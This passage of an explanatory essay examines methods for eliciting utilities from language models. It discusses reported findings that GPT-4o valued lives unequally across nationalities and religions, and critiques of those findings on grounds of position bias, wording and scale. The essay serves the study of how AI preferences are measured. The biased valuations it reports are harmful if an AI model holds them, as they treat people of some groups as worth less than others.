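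1. They described two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.
2. They fitted a Thurstonian model in which each outcome has its own average utility and its own standard deviation, and the fluctuations are independent.
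3. To compare groups of people, they used outcomes that save different numbers of lives and fitted the curve U = a × ln(N) + b for each group, where N is the number saved.
4. They then calculated how many lives in one group had the same utility as a given number in another.

The larger models' choices fitted such utilities better, and the chance of a cycle fell below 1 per cent for the largest. The exchange rates attracted more attention. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's.

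If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate is

e^((b₁ − b₂)/a).

The noise scale affects a and b equally and cancels out, as it does in willingness to pay. But the rate depends as much on how the model responds to numbers as on how it responds to nationality. Here are two invented models for which the difference between two utilities has a standard deviation of 1:

| | Model 1 (a = 1) | Model 2 (a = 0.11) |
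|---|---|---|
| Picks one Japanese life over one American life | 99% | 60% |
| Picks saving 200 people over 100 from the same country | 76% | 53% |
| American lives per Japanese life | 10 | 10 |

Model 1 has a strong preference between the countries, while Model 2 has a slight one and its choices barely depend on the numbers. Both have an exchange rate of ten, so a reader also needs the choice probabilities to tell them apart.

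Critics objected that the models often picked "A" or "B" regardless of what the letters stood for. In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this to express indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It always picked the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and always picked the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging choices across the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

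The example shows that GPT-4o responds to the amounts, but not that it is indifferent at $3,000. Suppose the car is ahead by 1 on the log-odds scale and being listed first adds 4. The model then picks the car 99 per cent of the time when it comes first and 5 per cent when it comes second. The average is 52 per cent, which looks like indifference, but removing the effect of position would give 73 per cent. Averaging would improve the predictions here too, because it removes most of the bias.

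Another criticism was that a model asked which state of the world it prefers may compare two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stating explicitly that the people in the other group would die. The preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. The researchers replied that they had meant to ask about states of the world, and that their questions about terminal illness already implied a choice between the groups. They also reported that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

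Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes, including seven languages, different option labels, and minor rewording. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated. However, a correlation stays the same if every utility doubles, and a particular exchange rate could change a lot even when correlations across hundreds of outcomes are high. Arctotherium later applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, but repeating similar questions can't settle a dispute about their wording.

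Asking about the same preference in different ways is a better test of whether the utilities measure degrees of preference. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) has models judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms for a person whose wishes they have read. It checks whether a single dollar value for each item can explain the average answers to several types of question. The answers failed this test, so if the person's preferences can be expressed in dollars, the answers to at least some types of question must misstate them.

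In the study of paying extra for a view, some choices gave no usable measure of how strong a preference was. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to act as a student on a budget, it always chose by price. Its choices were perfectly predictable, but they couldn't show how much any other feature was worth.

Researchers can also check whether a model works harder for an outcome with a higher fitted utility. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models wrote competition entries after learning that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. The outcomes came from the top or bottom third of each model's utility ranking, and judges compared the entries in both orders. The fitted utilities had predicted more than 85 per cent of held-out choices in every case, but the study reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. The models may have done their best whatever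 the prize, or treated the sponsor as fictional. If so, the quality of their work would reveal little about strength of preference, even if the utilities were accurate.
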